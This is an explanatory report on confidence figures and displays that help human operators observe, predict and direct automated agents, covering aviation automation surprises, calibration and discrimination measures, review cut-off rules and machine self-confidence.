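# Summary confidence metrics for making automated agents observable and predictable to human operators

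## Why operators need to see and foresee what a machine is doing

A summary confidence metric is a single figure or label that expresses how likely an automated agent, or a group of agents, is to be right or to succeed. An agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with some independence. An operator is a person who supervises, relies on or can overrule one or more agents. Designers put these metrics on operators' screens because nobody can read everything that a group of busy agents produces. The case for showing operators anything comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers found that people supervise a machine badly when they cannot see what it is doing or foresee what it will do next.

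An operator on night duty at a payments company might work with five software agents that watch the company's servers, look for faults and propose repairs. When payments start to fail, the screen shows "Restart the main database, 82% confident, 4 of 5 agents agree." The operator can accept, refuse, or spend time looking further while more payments fail. A restart will probably clear the fault if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the restart may interrupt a backup and make the situation much worse. The message is relevant to that choice, but it leaves out what the agents have already tried, why one of them disagrees, and what any of them will do once the database is running again.

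### Lessons from the cockpit

The demand for visible automation is much older than AI agents, and most of the early evidence came from aviation. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot kept the plane from swinging to the right until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it was severely damaged.

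In another of Norman's cases, from a 1987 voluntary incident report, a jet at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one wing while the autopilot quietly held the plane level. The flight engineer happened to notice an odd reading on a fuel gauge and mentioned it. Only after that did the captain see that the control wheel was turned to the right. The plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and it began to roll when the crew switched the autopilot off.

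In both cases, the autopilot moved the same wheel that the pilots use, so the crew could have spotted the trouble by watching it, but nobody did. When Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer also missed the wheel's movement, despite having read the report of the original incident.

Many critics at the time blamed such episodes on too much automation. Norman disagreed, citing a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, and possibly died, during the approach. The first officer called out that the plane was low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the first officer could not tell from the silence that anything was wrong. All three cases lacked feedback. If a captain handed the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot, Norman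 argues, the first officer would soon mention having to correct more and more, and the captain would look for the reason. Autopilots gave no such warning. Norman's explanation is that the equipment works without it, so designers consider the job done once the equipment works.

Three chosen cases cannot establish how often silent correction ends badly, and Norman grants that accident rates fell as automation spread. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on a wider range of evidence, consisting of conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots described automation that was "strong but sometimes silent", and typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter call it an automation surprise when a crew discovers that the aircraft is not doing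 what they thought they had set it up to do. Crews seldom discovered this from the displays. They usually noticed when the plane flew past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time left.

Most of these surprises did no harm, because pilots are good at recovering. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without a new instruction, the crew didn't fully understand how it worked, and there was only weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. All three conditions could easily occur together with the payments operator's five agents.

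Training only partly closes the gaps in operators' understanding. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% for the hardest event to 86% for the easiest. Although the pilots work with this kind of equipment, how well they understood it depended heavily on the situation. An operator may likewise understand an agent well in most situations but hardly at all in a critical one.

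Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability from observability, which matters for any plan to add a number to a screen. Data availability means that information exists somewhere on the display, while observability concerns "the cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data". In the fuel-leak case, the control wheel was available but barely observable. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. To do this, they argue, feedback has to highlight changes and events, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance without reading and combining separate items. They also warn against adding one indicator for each problem as it turns up, because the indicators then compete for the attention they were meant to save.

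### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned these findings into a design principle. They observe that investigators usually attribute failures of human-machine systems to human error, yet many of these systems work only because people make up for "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents". They want two properties built in from the start. Observability means that users can follow what the agents are doing and will do next, and can relate this to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect the agents fluently when they see a need to.

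The second property matters because an operator who can see what the machine is doing may still have no good way to respond. Woods and Sarter had already described the usual arrangement, in which the machine does the whole job until the person takes over all of it. The person must then handle a deteriorating situation just as they lose the machine's help.

In the 2002 version, foresight is part of observability. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) makes predictability a separate requirement. It builds on a 2004 list of ten challenges for making automation a "team player", in which mutual predictability comes third and directability fourth. "Mutual" means that the machine should also be able to anticipate the person. Other challenges include revealing status and intentions, managing attention and limiting the effort spent on coordination, since every signal takes somebody's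 time. The 2004 paper describes a trade-off in which an agent that adapts more readily to circumstances may be harder for people to predict.

Johnson and colleagues define observability as making the pertinent parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to others. They define predictability as acting in ways that others can reasonably rely on when planning their own actions, and directability as being able to direct others' behavior and take direction from them. They add to the earlier work by deriving these three requirements from interdependence, which they define as the relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage what they need, or could usefully get, from each other in a joint task.

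In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a robot can steer around obstacles but is not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through one. A person looking at a picture can often tell. If the designer decides to use that ability, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the robot must dependably ask before it proceeds (predictability), and the person's answer must change what the robot does (directability). An earlier research system met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed an image of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. The requirements arise only because the designer decided to use the person's judgment, so whether a display is observable enough depends on the particular decision and the person who has to make it. Johnson and colleagues therefore tell designers to aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability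 rather than the maximum, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

Their own team learned some of this from failures in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. For a task that involved picking up a hose, the team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grip, the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either, and the attempts kept failing. The developers then let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a picture of each upcoming action. But an operator who saw a mistake coming could still only abort, so the final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

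The team used 50 scripts during the contest's five hose runs. Half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered each time. The team won with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up, though this is weak evidence for this one feature because the teams differed in many other ways. The sequence of repairs is better evidence, although it comes from the developers' own account. They first improved visibility, which fixed part of the problem, and then added control, which fixed the rest.

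MITRE, a non-profit that does research and engineering for the US government, then tried to put the principle into a form that people who buy and build military systems would use. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, went through 76 papers, summarized 39 and sorted the advice into ten themes. Three of these are observability, predictability and directability. The others are directing attention, exploring the solution space, adaptability, common ground, calibrated trust, information presentation and design process. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, stated the advice as requirements for what the automation "shall" do.

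The guide's observability requirements cover how reliable the system is, what it is doing, and what it intends to do. In sample requests for an Army planning tool, a planner wants to know whether position data came from a military-grade or a commercial source, because that affects the chance of error. The planner also wants to examine how the tool derived its targets and to see projected fuel use with its uncertainty. McDermott and colleagues expect designers to select and adapt the requirements, and they admit that some contradict each other. The requirements are recommendations with citations, and the guide does not estimate how much an operator gains when a system meets them.

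These demands are greater with groups of agents. Woods (2025), in the lecture slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, applies the principle to present-day AI agents and draws on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. In those cases, one automated system could hide another's misbehavior, and hidden links between systems could turn deliberate backups into what was effectively a single point of failure. Woods concludes that people need new kinds of observability when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation. One proposed remedy is a "What's Next" diagram, which lets a person look ahead at what each agent in a suite will do given everything else that is going on. Woods says custom examples exist but no tools yet produce such diagrams at scale.

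### Summary metrics and how to judge them

The appeal of a summary confidence metric is that it is far smaller than a diagram of what every agent will do next. It can be a stated probability, such as the 82% on the payments operator's screen, or an agreement score, which is the share of agents that give the same answer or the share of a single agent's repeated runs that produce the same answer. Any screen that shows an operator how far several agents agree is a consensus display. The coarsest form of the metric is a label such as "high" or "low". The operator then has no arithmetic to do but cannot see the cut-off, which for "high" might be 70% in one product and 95% in another.

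An agreement score of four out of five is easy to confuse with a probability of 82%, because it can be written as 80%. But the score only counts matching answers and doesn't measure the probability that they are right. Five agents that read the same faulty sensor can all agree on a wrong answer. The 82% is also ambiguous, because the screen doesn't show what it is the probability of. It could be the chance that the database is at fault, that a restart would restore payments, or that a restart would do so without damaging the backup. These chances can differ, since a restart may be a bad idea even if the diagnosis is correct.

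Two properties determine how accurate a confidence figure is. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. About 80% of the recommendations marked 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. Statisticians have formulas for both, but an example is enough to show the difference. Suppose three agents each make twenty recommendations, and each agent is right sixteen times.

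| Agent | Stated confidence | Outcome | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all twenty | 16 right, 4 wrong | Exact | None |
| B | 99% on sixteen, 90% on four | All of the 99% cases right, all of the 90% cases wrong | Poor | Perfect |
| C | 90% on ten, 70% on ten | 9 of the 90% cases right, 7 of the 70% cases right | Exact | Some |

(In practice twenty cases are far too few to establish calibration. They serve here only to keep the sums short.)

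Agent A's confidence figure matches its overall accuracy, but it never changes, so it can't help an operator choose between cases. Agent B's figure greatly overstates its accuracy, but an operator who had learned to accept 99% and refuse 90% would never make a mistake.

Reliance means acting on an agent's output. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose the operator working with Agent C accepts everything marked 90% and rejects everything marked 70%. The operator then accepts one wrong recommendation and rejects seven right ones, making eight errors. An operator who ignored the figure and accepted everything would have made four. Which result is worse depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If a wrong restart destroys data and rejecting a right one delays work by ten minutes, the cautious rule may well be better. Perfect calibration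 did not determine how well the operator decided, and an operator could have made flawless decisions with a poorly calibrated figure. The figure's accuracy and its effect on people's decisions therefore need separate evidence.

### One figure against the requirements

The principle that operators need to see and foresee what a machine is doing also supports condensing the information they receive. Woods and Sarter want displays that pilots can check at a glance. McDermott and colleagues call for displays that people can scan quickly for anomalies, with the integration and calculation already done, especially under time pressure. For calibrated trust, they also want the system to distinguish situations in which people can rely on it, those that need closer oversight and those in which its performance is unacceptable. A three-level label could make these distinctions, provided somebody has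 checked the levels against results. A person in charge of many agents also has reason to look first at an agent whose figure drops.

On the 747, a gauge that fell steadily as the engine lost power would probably have made the crew look for a cause, even if it had explained nothing. But a confidence score would not necessarily have fallen, because the autopilot was keeping the plane level. The estimated probability of staying level over the next minute could have stood near 100% until shortly before the roll, even as the amount of correction still in reserve shrank. A single number could have warned the crew if the designers had chosen to base it on that reserve instead of the chance of success, but they would have had to know in advance which quantity mattered.

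A confidence figure contributes to at most four of the fourteen requirements for observability in the MITRE guide: feedback on reliability, feedback on current performance, communicating capability in different situations, and attaching uncertainty to projections. Even there the contribution is partial, since the reliability requirement also covers the factors that affect reliability, which a figure of 82% does not identify. The other ten concern things no score can convey, such as goals, progress, difficulties, intermediate results, the reasoning behind an action, and changes in who is responsible for what. A three-level model of agent transparency, which researchers have used in simulations with pilots and supervisors of robots, likewise treats an agent's present activity, its reasoning and its projections as separate things to display.

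The payments operator's screen does not show current activity, so the operator cannot tell whether an agent has already restarted something else and caused the failures that the others are now diagnosing. It also does not show whether the agents are trying to restore payments as fast as possible or to protect the data, which affects how the operator should judge a restart. The agents' reasons, the most useful thing to know about a four-to-one split, are missing too. The agreement score is the same whether the fifth agent is simply worse than the rest or is the only one that checked whether a backup was running. Woods's point about backups that share a hidden link applies to the other four, whose agreement is weak evidence if they all relied on one broken monitoring feed.

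Predictability covers both what an agent will do next and how well it will do it, and a confidence figure describes only the second. Even a very small signal can help with the first if it is tied to a specific future action. In the robotics contest, Johnson and colleagues showed their operator a virtual arm in the position that the real one would take, colored green if the robot could reach that position and red if it could not. The color carried a single bit of information, but it worked because it was attached to a picture of what the robot would do. Pairing the 82% with "Restart the main database" also ties it to a specific action, but only for one step. The operator still cannot foresee whether the agents will then retry the failed payments, restart a second system or wait for instructions.

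The screen need not show everything. Woods's slides also report a study in which explanations from an AI system did not improve how people and the system performed together, and the aviation cases include crews who missed important cues because there were too many alerts. By the standard of Johnson and colleagues, a display should suffice for the decision at hand. If a restart were harmless and easy to undo, and the operator only had to pick which proposals to check by hand, one good figure might be enough. It is not enough when the restart could put a backup at risk. An operator who doubts the 82% can refuse the restart, but cannot correct the assumption that produced that figure or tell the agents to let the backup finish first.

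## What a single confidence figure can tell an operator in theory

A confidence figure is worth showing to an operator if it leads them to better decisions than they would make without it. How often it can do this depends on its calibration, its discrimination, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and what the operator already knows. All of these can be expressed as formulas, and small worked examples show how they interact.

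### Measures of calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts an agent's past recommendations into bins by stated confidence. In each bin k, the evaluator takes the average stated confidence, pₖ, and the share of recommendations that turned out right, qₖ. The ECE is the average gap between the two, where wₖ is the share of all recommendations in that bin:

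ECE = Σ wₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Agent B in the earlier example gave 99% confidence on sixteen right answers and 90% on four wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. Agents A and C both have an ECE of zero.

A system can get a perfect ECE simply by always stating its overall success rate, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and this is all Agent A does. The choice of bins also affects ECE. Suppose one bin runs from 80% to 90%, and an agent is right 89% of the time when it states 81% but 81% of the time when it states 89%. If it states both figures equally often, the errors cancel and the bin shows no gap, although every figure is off by eight points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can hide calibration error in this way but cannot add any, so even with plenty of data the true error may be larger than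 the reported one.

For discrimination, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones an operator would accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the area as a probability, where C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and C⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one:

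AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence figure than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Agent C's sixteen right and four wrong recommendations make 64 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right one has the higher figure in 27 pairs and ties in 30. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (27 + 15) / 64, or 0.66. Because only the ranking counts, the measure also works for agreement scores, which are not probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for this reason to compare a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers.

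The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. An 82% recommendation adds 0.03 if it is right and 0.67 if it is wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how the score splits into parts. The expected score within a bin is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ², which rearranges to (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Adding up the bins, with q̄ for the overall share of right answers, gives:

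Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄)

Statisticians call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because the term is a penalty for miscalibration, and its best value is zero. Resolution is larger when success rates differ more between bins. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent is right, so changing the confidence figure cannot affect it.

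| Agent | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.188 | 1.00 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| C | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.150 |

Agent B has the worst Brier score of the three, even though its figure separates right from wrong perfectly. That score is fair if the operator takes the figures at face value, but not if the operator has learned to reject anything B rates at 90%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that resolution is the variance of the figures after replacing each one with its observed success rate, so it measures what an operator could still use after learning the agent's record. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that even a completely inverted score has the highest possible resolution. That resolution helps only an operator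 who knows the score is inverted.

### When an operator should review a recommendation

Suppose an operator can either accept a recommendation or review it first. Accepting costs nothing if the recommendation is right and L if it is wrong. A review costs c and catches every error. If p is the probability that the recommendation is right, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average, so the operator should review when

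(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

With L = 100 and c = 10, the cut-off is 90%. The example has 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and three perfectly calibrated displays.

| Display | Wrong acceptances | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 3 | 40 | 700 |
| 100% on 80, 0% on 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |

The constant 80% is below the cut-off, so the operator reviews everything. This costs less than accepting everything, which would cost 2,000, but an operator who knew the agent's overall success rate would have done the same without any display. The two-level display saves 300 compared with reviewing everything, because the operator can use it to pick out 60 cases that are safe enough to accept. Three of those go wrong, at a cost of 300, and reviewing the other 40 costs 400.

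Better discrimination saves money only if it puts some cases on the other side of the cut-off. A calibrated display with 85% on half of the cases and 75% on the rest has some discrimination, but the operator would still review all 100. The value of the two-level display also depends on L, the cost of a wrong acceptance. If L is only 20, the operator should accept even the 57.5% cases and will pay 400 with or without the display. If L is 1,000, the operator should review even the 95% cases and will pay 1,000 either way. With reviews at 10 each, this display is useful only when L is between about 24 and 200. At the same 82%, the payments operator could be justified in accepting a restart on a quiet night and reviewing it when a backup is running.

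The Brier score does not account for the operator's actual costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that it amounts to averaging the avoidable loss over every cost ratio from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. In the review problem, the ratio is c/L. If an operator knows that a wrong restart is at least five times as bad as a review, only ratios from 0 to 0.2 are relevant. The paper proposes averaging over a plausible range of costs instead, which seems a better way to choose between displays when someone can estimate that range.

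Miscalibration likewise does harm when it moves a figure across the cut-off. If the two-level display showed 92% instead of 57.5% for the 40 weaker cases, the operator would accept everything and pay 2,000. But if it showed 99% and 40% instead of 95% and 57.5%, the operator would make the same choices and still pay 700, despite an ECE of 0.094. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives another example, in which the ECE is 0.2 and the decision maker loses nothing.

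In the accept-or-review problem, the extra loss per recommendation still cannot exceed L times the ECE, provided the ECE is computed without letting errors within a bin cancel out. For the overconfident display, that limit is 13.8 and the actual extra loss is 13. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states a general version of this limit for the worst case over a broad class of decisions with bounded payoffs.

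All of this assumes an operator who treats the figure as the true probability, knows both costs, and can express them on one scale. It also assumes that review catches every error, which is optimistic. If review catches only a share r of errors, the rule becomes r(1 − p)L > c. With r = 0.8, the cut-off drops from 90% to 87.5%. An operator whose reviews are less effective should therefore review fewer cases, because each review prevents less loss on average. Reviews may also cost more as they pile up, particularly while payments are failing.

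### What averaging hides

When several agents each give a figure, the simplest way to combine them is to average. The mean of five agents' figures is 70% if all five give 70%, but also if three give 95% and two give 32.5%. An operator who sees only the mean cannot tell whether two of the agents rated the restart more likely to fail than succeed. Calibrated agents that made full use of the same evidence would all give the same figure. A wide split therefore suggests that some agents have evidence the others lack, or that some are poorly calibrated or using their evidence badly, and any of these would be worth investigating.

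The mean can also be a poor estimate of the probability. Suppose that 80% of recommendations are right overall, that each agent is calibrated, and that the agents' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives the combined odds:

combined odds = base odds × Π (agent's odds / base odds)

An agent that reports 70% has found some evidence against the recommendation, because the base rate is 80%. If all five agents report 70% and their evidence is independent, the probability that the recommendation is correct falls to 21%. The same formula gives 86% for the split panel, although the mean is 70% in both cases. If a wrong acceptance costs 50 and a review costs 10, the operator should accept a recommendation only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. The operator should therefore accept the split panel's recommendation and review the one for which every agent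 reports 70%.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the errors of different AI models can overlap. If the five agents at 70% all read the same monitoring feed, their figures count one piece of evidence five times, and the right answer is still 70%. To know whether the right answer is 21% or 70%, the operator has to know where the agents got their information, and neither the mean nor the five separate figures can show that.

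Averaging calibrated figures can produce miscalibrated ones. Suppose an operator averages the two-level display with an agent that always states 80%. Both are calibrated, but the average is 87.5% on the 60 stronger cases, where the true rate is 95%, and 68.75% on the 40 weaker ones, where the true rate is 57.5%. Both averages are below the 90% cut-off, so the operator goes back to reviewing everything and loses the saving of 300. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proves that any average that gives weight to two or more different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated.

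The average is usually underconfident, because disagreement pulls it towards the middle. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. A common correction for underconfidence is to push the average closer to 0% or 100%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* suggests that this simple correction is right only when the base rate is 50%. With a base rate of 80%, it would raise the five agents' 70%, although their independent evidence should lower it.

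### Losses between agents, and when to call a person

An average is one example of a message that contains less information than the evidence behind it. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, analyze this kind of loss in networks of agents built on large language models (LLMs). In their model, evidence enters the network, agents pass messages to one another, and the last agent chooses an action or calls in a human reviewer. They first prove that no arrangement of agents can outperform a single ideal decision maker with the same evidence. Additional agents can help if they bring in new information, but the ideal decision maker gains nothing from another agent that rereads the same transcript.

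They then calculate what a message loses. Under the Brier score, the loss is the average squared difference between the probability that the full evidence supports and the probability that the message supports. Suppose the full evidence supports 95% on 60 cases and 57.5% on 40, and the message is always "80%". The loss is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.225², or about 0.034, which is exactly the resolution of the two-level display. (Ao and colleagues add up both outcomes, which doubles the number.)

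For a single decision with fixed costs, heavy compression can be harmless. A light that is green for the 60 stronger cases and red for the 40 weaker ones would give the same total of 700 as the two percentages. But the light has the 90% cut-off built in. If L rises to 1,000 because a backup is running, an operator who follows the light will accept three wrong recommendations, for a total of 3,400. An operator who sees 95% can tell that every case now needs review, which brings the total to 1,000. This is a good reason to prefer a number to a label when the stakes vary and the operator knows them better than the designer did.

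Ao and colleagues prove a general form of the cut-off rule for human review. The system should call a person when the expected loss from the best automatic action exceeds the expected loss from review, and both may vary from case to case. They conclude that neither disagreement alone nor a fixed number of rounds of discussion should trigger a review. Under this rule, a harmless action can go ahead despite a four-to-one split, while a dangerous one needs a person even with unanimous confidence of 80%. Disagreement still matters as evidence because it can change the probability that the action is right, but under the theory it is not in itself a measure of risk.

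The analysis provides little guidance on how an operator should read a confidence display. It models review as a loss, which can reflect delay and the reviewer's quality. It also assumes that whoever acts on the final message makes perfect use of it, so it doesn't cover an operator who misreads a figure such as 82%.

Ao and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options. Alone, the model answered 90.7% correctly. In chains where each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, accuracy fell to 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five, below the 25% expected from guessing. The set-up probably exaggerates the effect, because the first agent was told to analyze the question without answering it. New information helped where the model needed it. A lookup tool raised accuracy on questions about invented entities from 24.3%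 to 82.7%, while access to Wikipedia did not raise accuracy on the ordinary questions above 90.7%.

In a comparison on 50 questions, three-agent chains that passed on a probability for each option got 75.2% right, against 58.1% for chains that passed on prose. This is some support for numerical summaries, but the chains differed in more than format. The first agent in the prose chain was not allowed to answer the question, and giving a probability for every option comes close to answering it. Four probabilities also carry more information than a single confidence figure.

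### When the figure does not fit the operator's own judgment

The review rule so far uses only the agent's confidence. An operator also has an opinion, often based on information the agent lacks, and this creates a problem that better calibration does not remove. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a person who forms their own level of confidence, sees the AI's figure, and then makes a yes-or-no decision. They call the person rational if raising either confidence level, or both, never makes them less willing to act.

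They prove that in some situations the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true success rate, yet every policy that is rational in this sense falls short of the best possible one. Their proof uses a small grid, shown below with example numbers. Each percentage is the share of recommendations that are right, and all six combinations are equally common.

| Operator's own confidence | AI shows 55% | AI shows 65% | AI shows 95% |
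|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | – | – |
| Medium | 35% | 95% | – |
| High | 95% | 35% | 95% |

The AI's figure is calibrated, because the average of each column matches its heading. The operator's confidence is informative too, with success rates of 35%, 65% and 75% in the three rows. But when the AI shows 65%, the recommendation is much more likely to succeed if the operator has medium confidence than if they have high confidence. This might happen if most faults that look familiar to the operator but leave the AI unsure are actually different faults that resemble familiar ones.

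With L = 100 and c = 10, the best policy accepts the three 95% combinations and reviews the three 35% ones. For 60 recommendations, ten of each kind, that costs 450. To follow this policy when the AI shows 65%, the operator would have to accept a recommendation if their own confidence is medium and review it if their own confidence is high. No operator who is rational in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's sense would do that. The best such an operator can do is accept only when the AI shows 95%, which costs 550. They would get the same result by ignoring their own judgment.

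The proposed remedy is to align the AI's confidence with the person's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the two aligned if the success rate never falls when either confidence level rises and the other does not fall. Under perfect alignment, some rational policy is always optimal, and small violations cause only small losses. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's figure separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the grid, the AI's 65% would become 95% for an operator with medium confidence and 35% for one with high confidence. The ordinary 90% cut-off would then reduce the cost to 450.

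This remedy is hard to build into a working display because the system has to record the operator's confidence before showing its own, and it needs enough past cases at each level to calibrate on. Two operators could also see different figures for the same recommendation. The theory assumes that there are only two outcomes and two choices, and that the person wants the best average result. It covers single decisions, but a restart often leads straight to another.

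Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared the theory with existing data on 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who judged paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and census records with AI advice. Alignment was best for the city photographs, the only task in which people with advice did better than the AI alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later ran a direct test in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. They recruited 703 people for a card game, 302 of them to supply data for recalibration. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three of the four groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the experimenters varied alignment by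 biasing which cards players saw. In the worst-aligned group, players saw too many red cards when the pile held fewer reds than the AI's figure implied, and too few when it held more.

Among players whose first guess was not the best available, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Among players who started with the best guess, the better-aligned groups did 1 or 2 points worse. The fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group's cards. For this group, multicalibration reduced the largest alignment violation from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The experiment shows a clear link between alignment and better decisions, but much weaker results for multicalibration. It is unclear how much of the 15-point difference the theorem explains,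 because the best result a rational player could reach hardly differed between the groups.

Alignment may also make it easier for a person to learn how to use an AI's confidence. With four levels of their own confidence and ten levels of the AI's, a person would otherwise have to learn about 40 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment the person needs only one cut-off on the AI's figure for each level of their own confidence, or four in total. In simulations based on the card game and the four earlier tasks, learning algorithms that relied on this structure had smaller total losses while learning than one that did not, except in the census task, where the success rate did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

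The learners in these simulations were algorithms that received the correct answer after every decision, whatever they chose. An operator who refuses a restart may never find out whether it would have worked.

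## How agents estimate their own confidence, and how accurate the estimates are

An agent on a long task makes many decisions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so a single confidence figure has to forecast how the whole run will end. Robotics researchers compute this forecast from the model that the robot already uses for planning. Agents built on language models usually have no planning model, so researchers ask the agent how confident it is, calculate confidence from the probabilities of the words it produces, or train an estimator on records of past runs.

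### Machine self-confidence

Machine self-confidence is an agent's own assessment of how well it can do a task. Hutchins and colleagues, who coined the term, had designers set the values by hand. Matthew Aitken, Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues wanted the robot to compute them, on a scale from −1 (no confidence) to 1 (complete confidence). *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the most developed version, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which splits the assessment into five factors.

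Such a score is an algorithmic assurance, which *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) defines as a programmed part of an agent that designers include expressly to calibrate the user's trust. Some assurances change how the agent works, while others, like the self-confidence score, only report on it. Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should try to influence what users do rather than how much trust they say they feel. They cite an earlier study in which feedback on a system's performance raised the trust people reported, but their behavior did not match it.

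In the 2024 paper's running example, a robot truck delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A supervisor who knows little about how the truck plans can authorize or cancel the trip. The truck plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward or penalty for each step. In one version, the truck earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal, loses 1,000 if the gang captures it, and loses 100 for every step on the road.

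| Factor | What it assesses | What could lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the planning problem matches what the supervisor wants | The truck may have translated a spoken request into the wrong rewards |
| Model and data validity | Whether the model's predictions match what the truck observes | The gang moves in ways that the model rates as very unlikely |
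| Solver quality | How good the plan is if the model is right | The truck has too little computing time to explore enough routes |
| Expected outcome assessment | Whether following the plan is likely to give acceptable results | Every road to the goal passes close to the gang |
| Historical performance and experience | How the truck and similar agents did on related tasks | Earlier deliveries on the same roads failed |

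Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for only two of the five, outcome assessment and solver quality.

For outcome assessment, the truck simulates the trip many times in its own model and adds up the points from each run. An evaluator chooses z\*, the lowest acceptable total. The truck then calculates two averages over all runs, where z is a run's total:

UPM = average of max(z − z\*, 0)

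LPM = average of max(z\* − z, 0)

The upper partial moment, UPM, measures how far runs exceed the standard, and the lower partial moment, LPM, measures how far they fall short. In its simplest form, the score is:

outcome assessment = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

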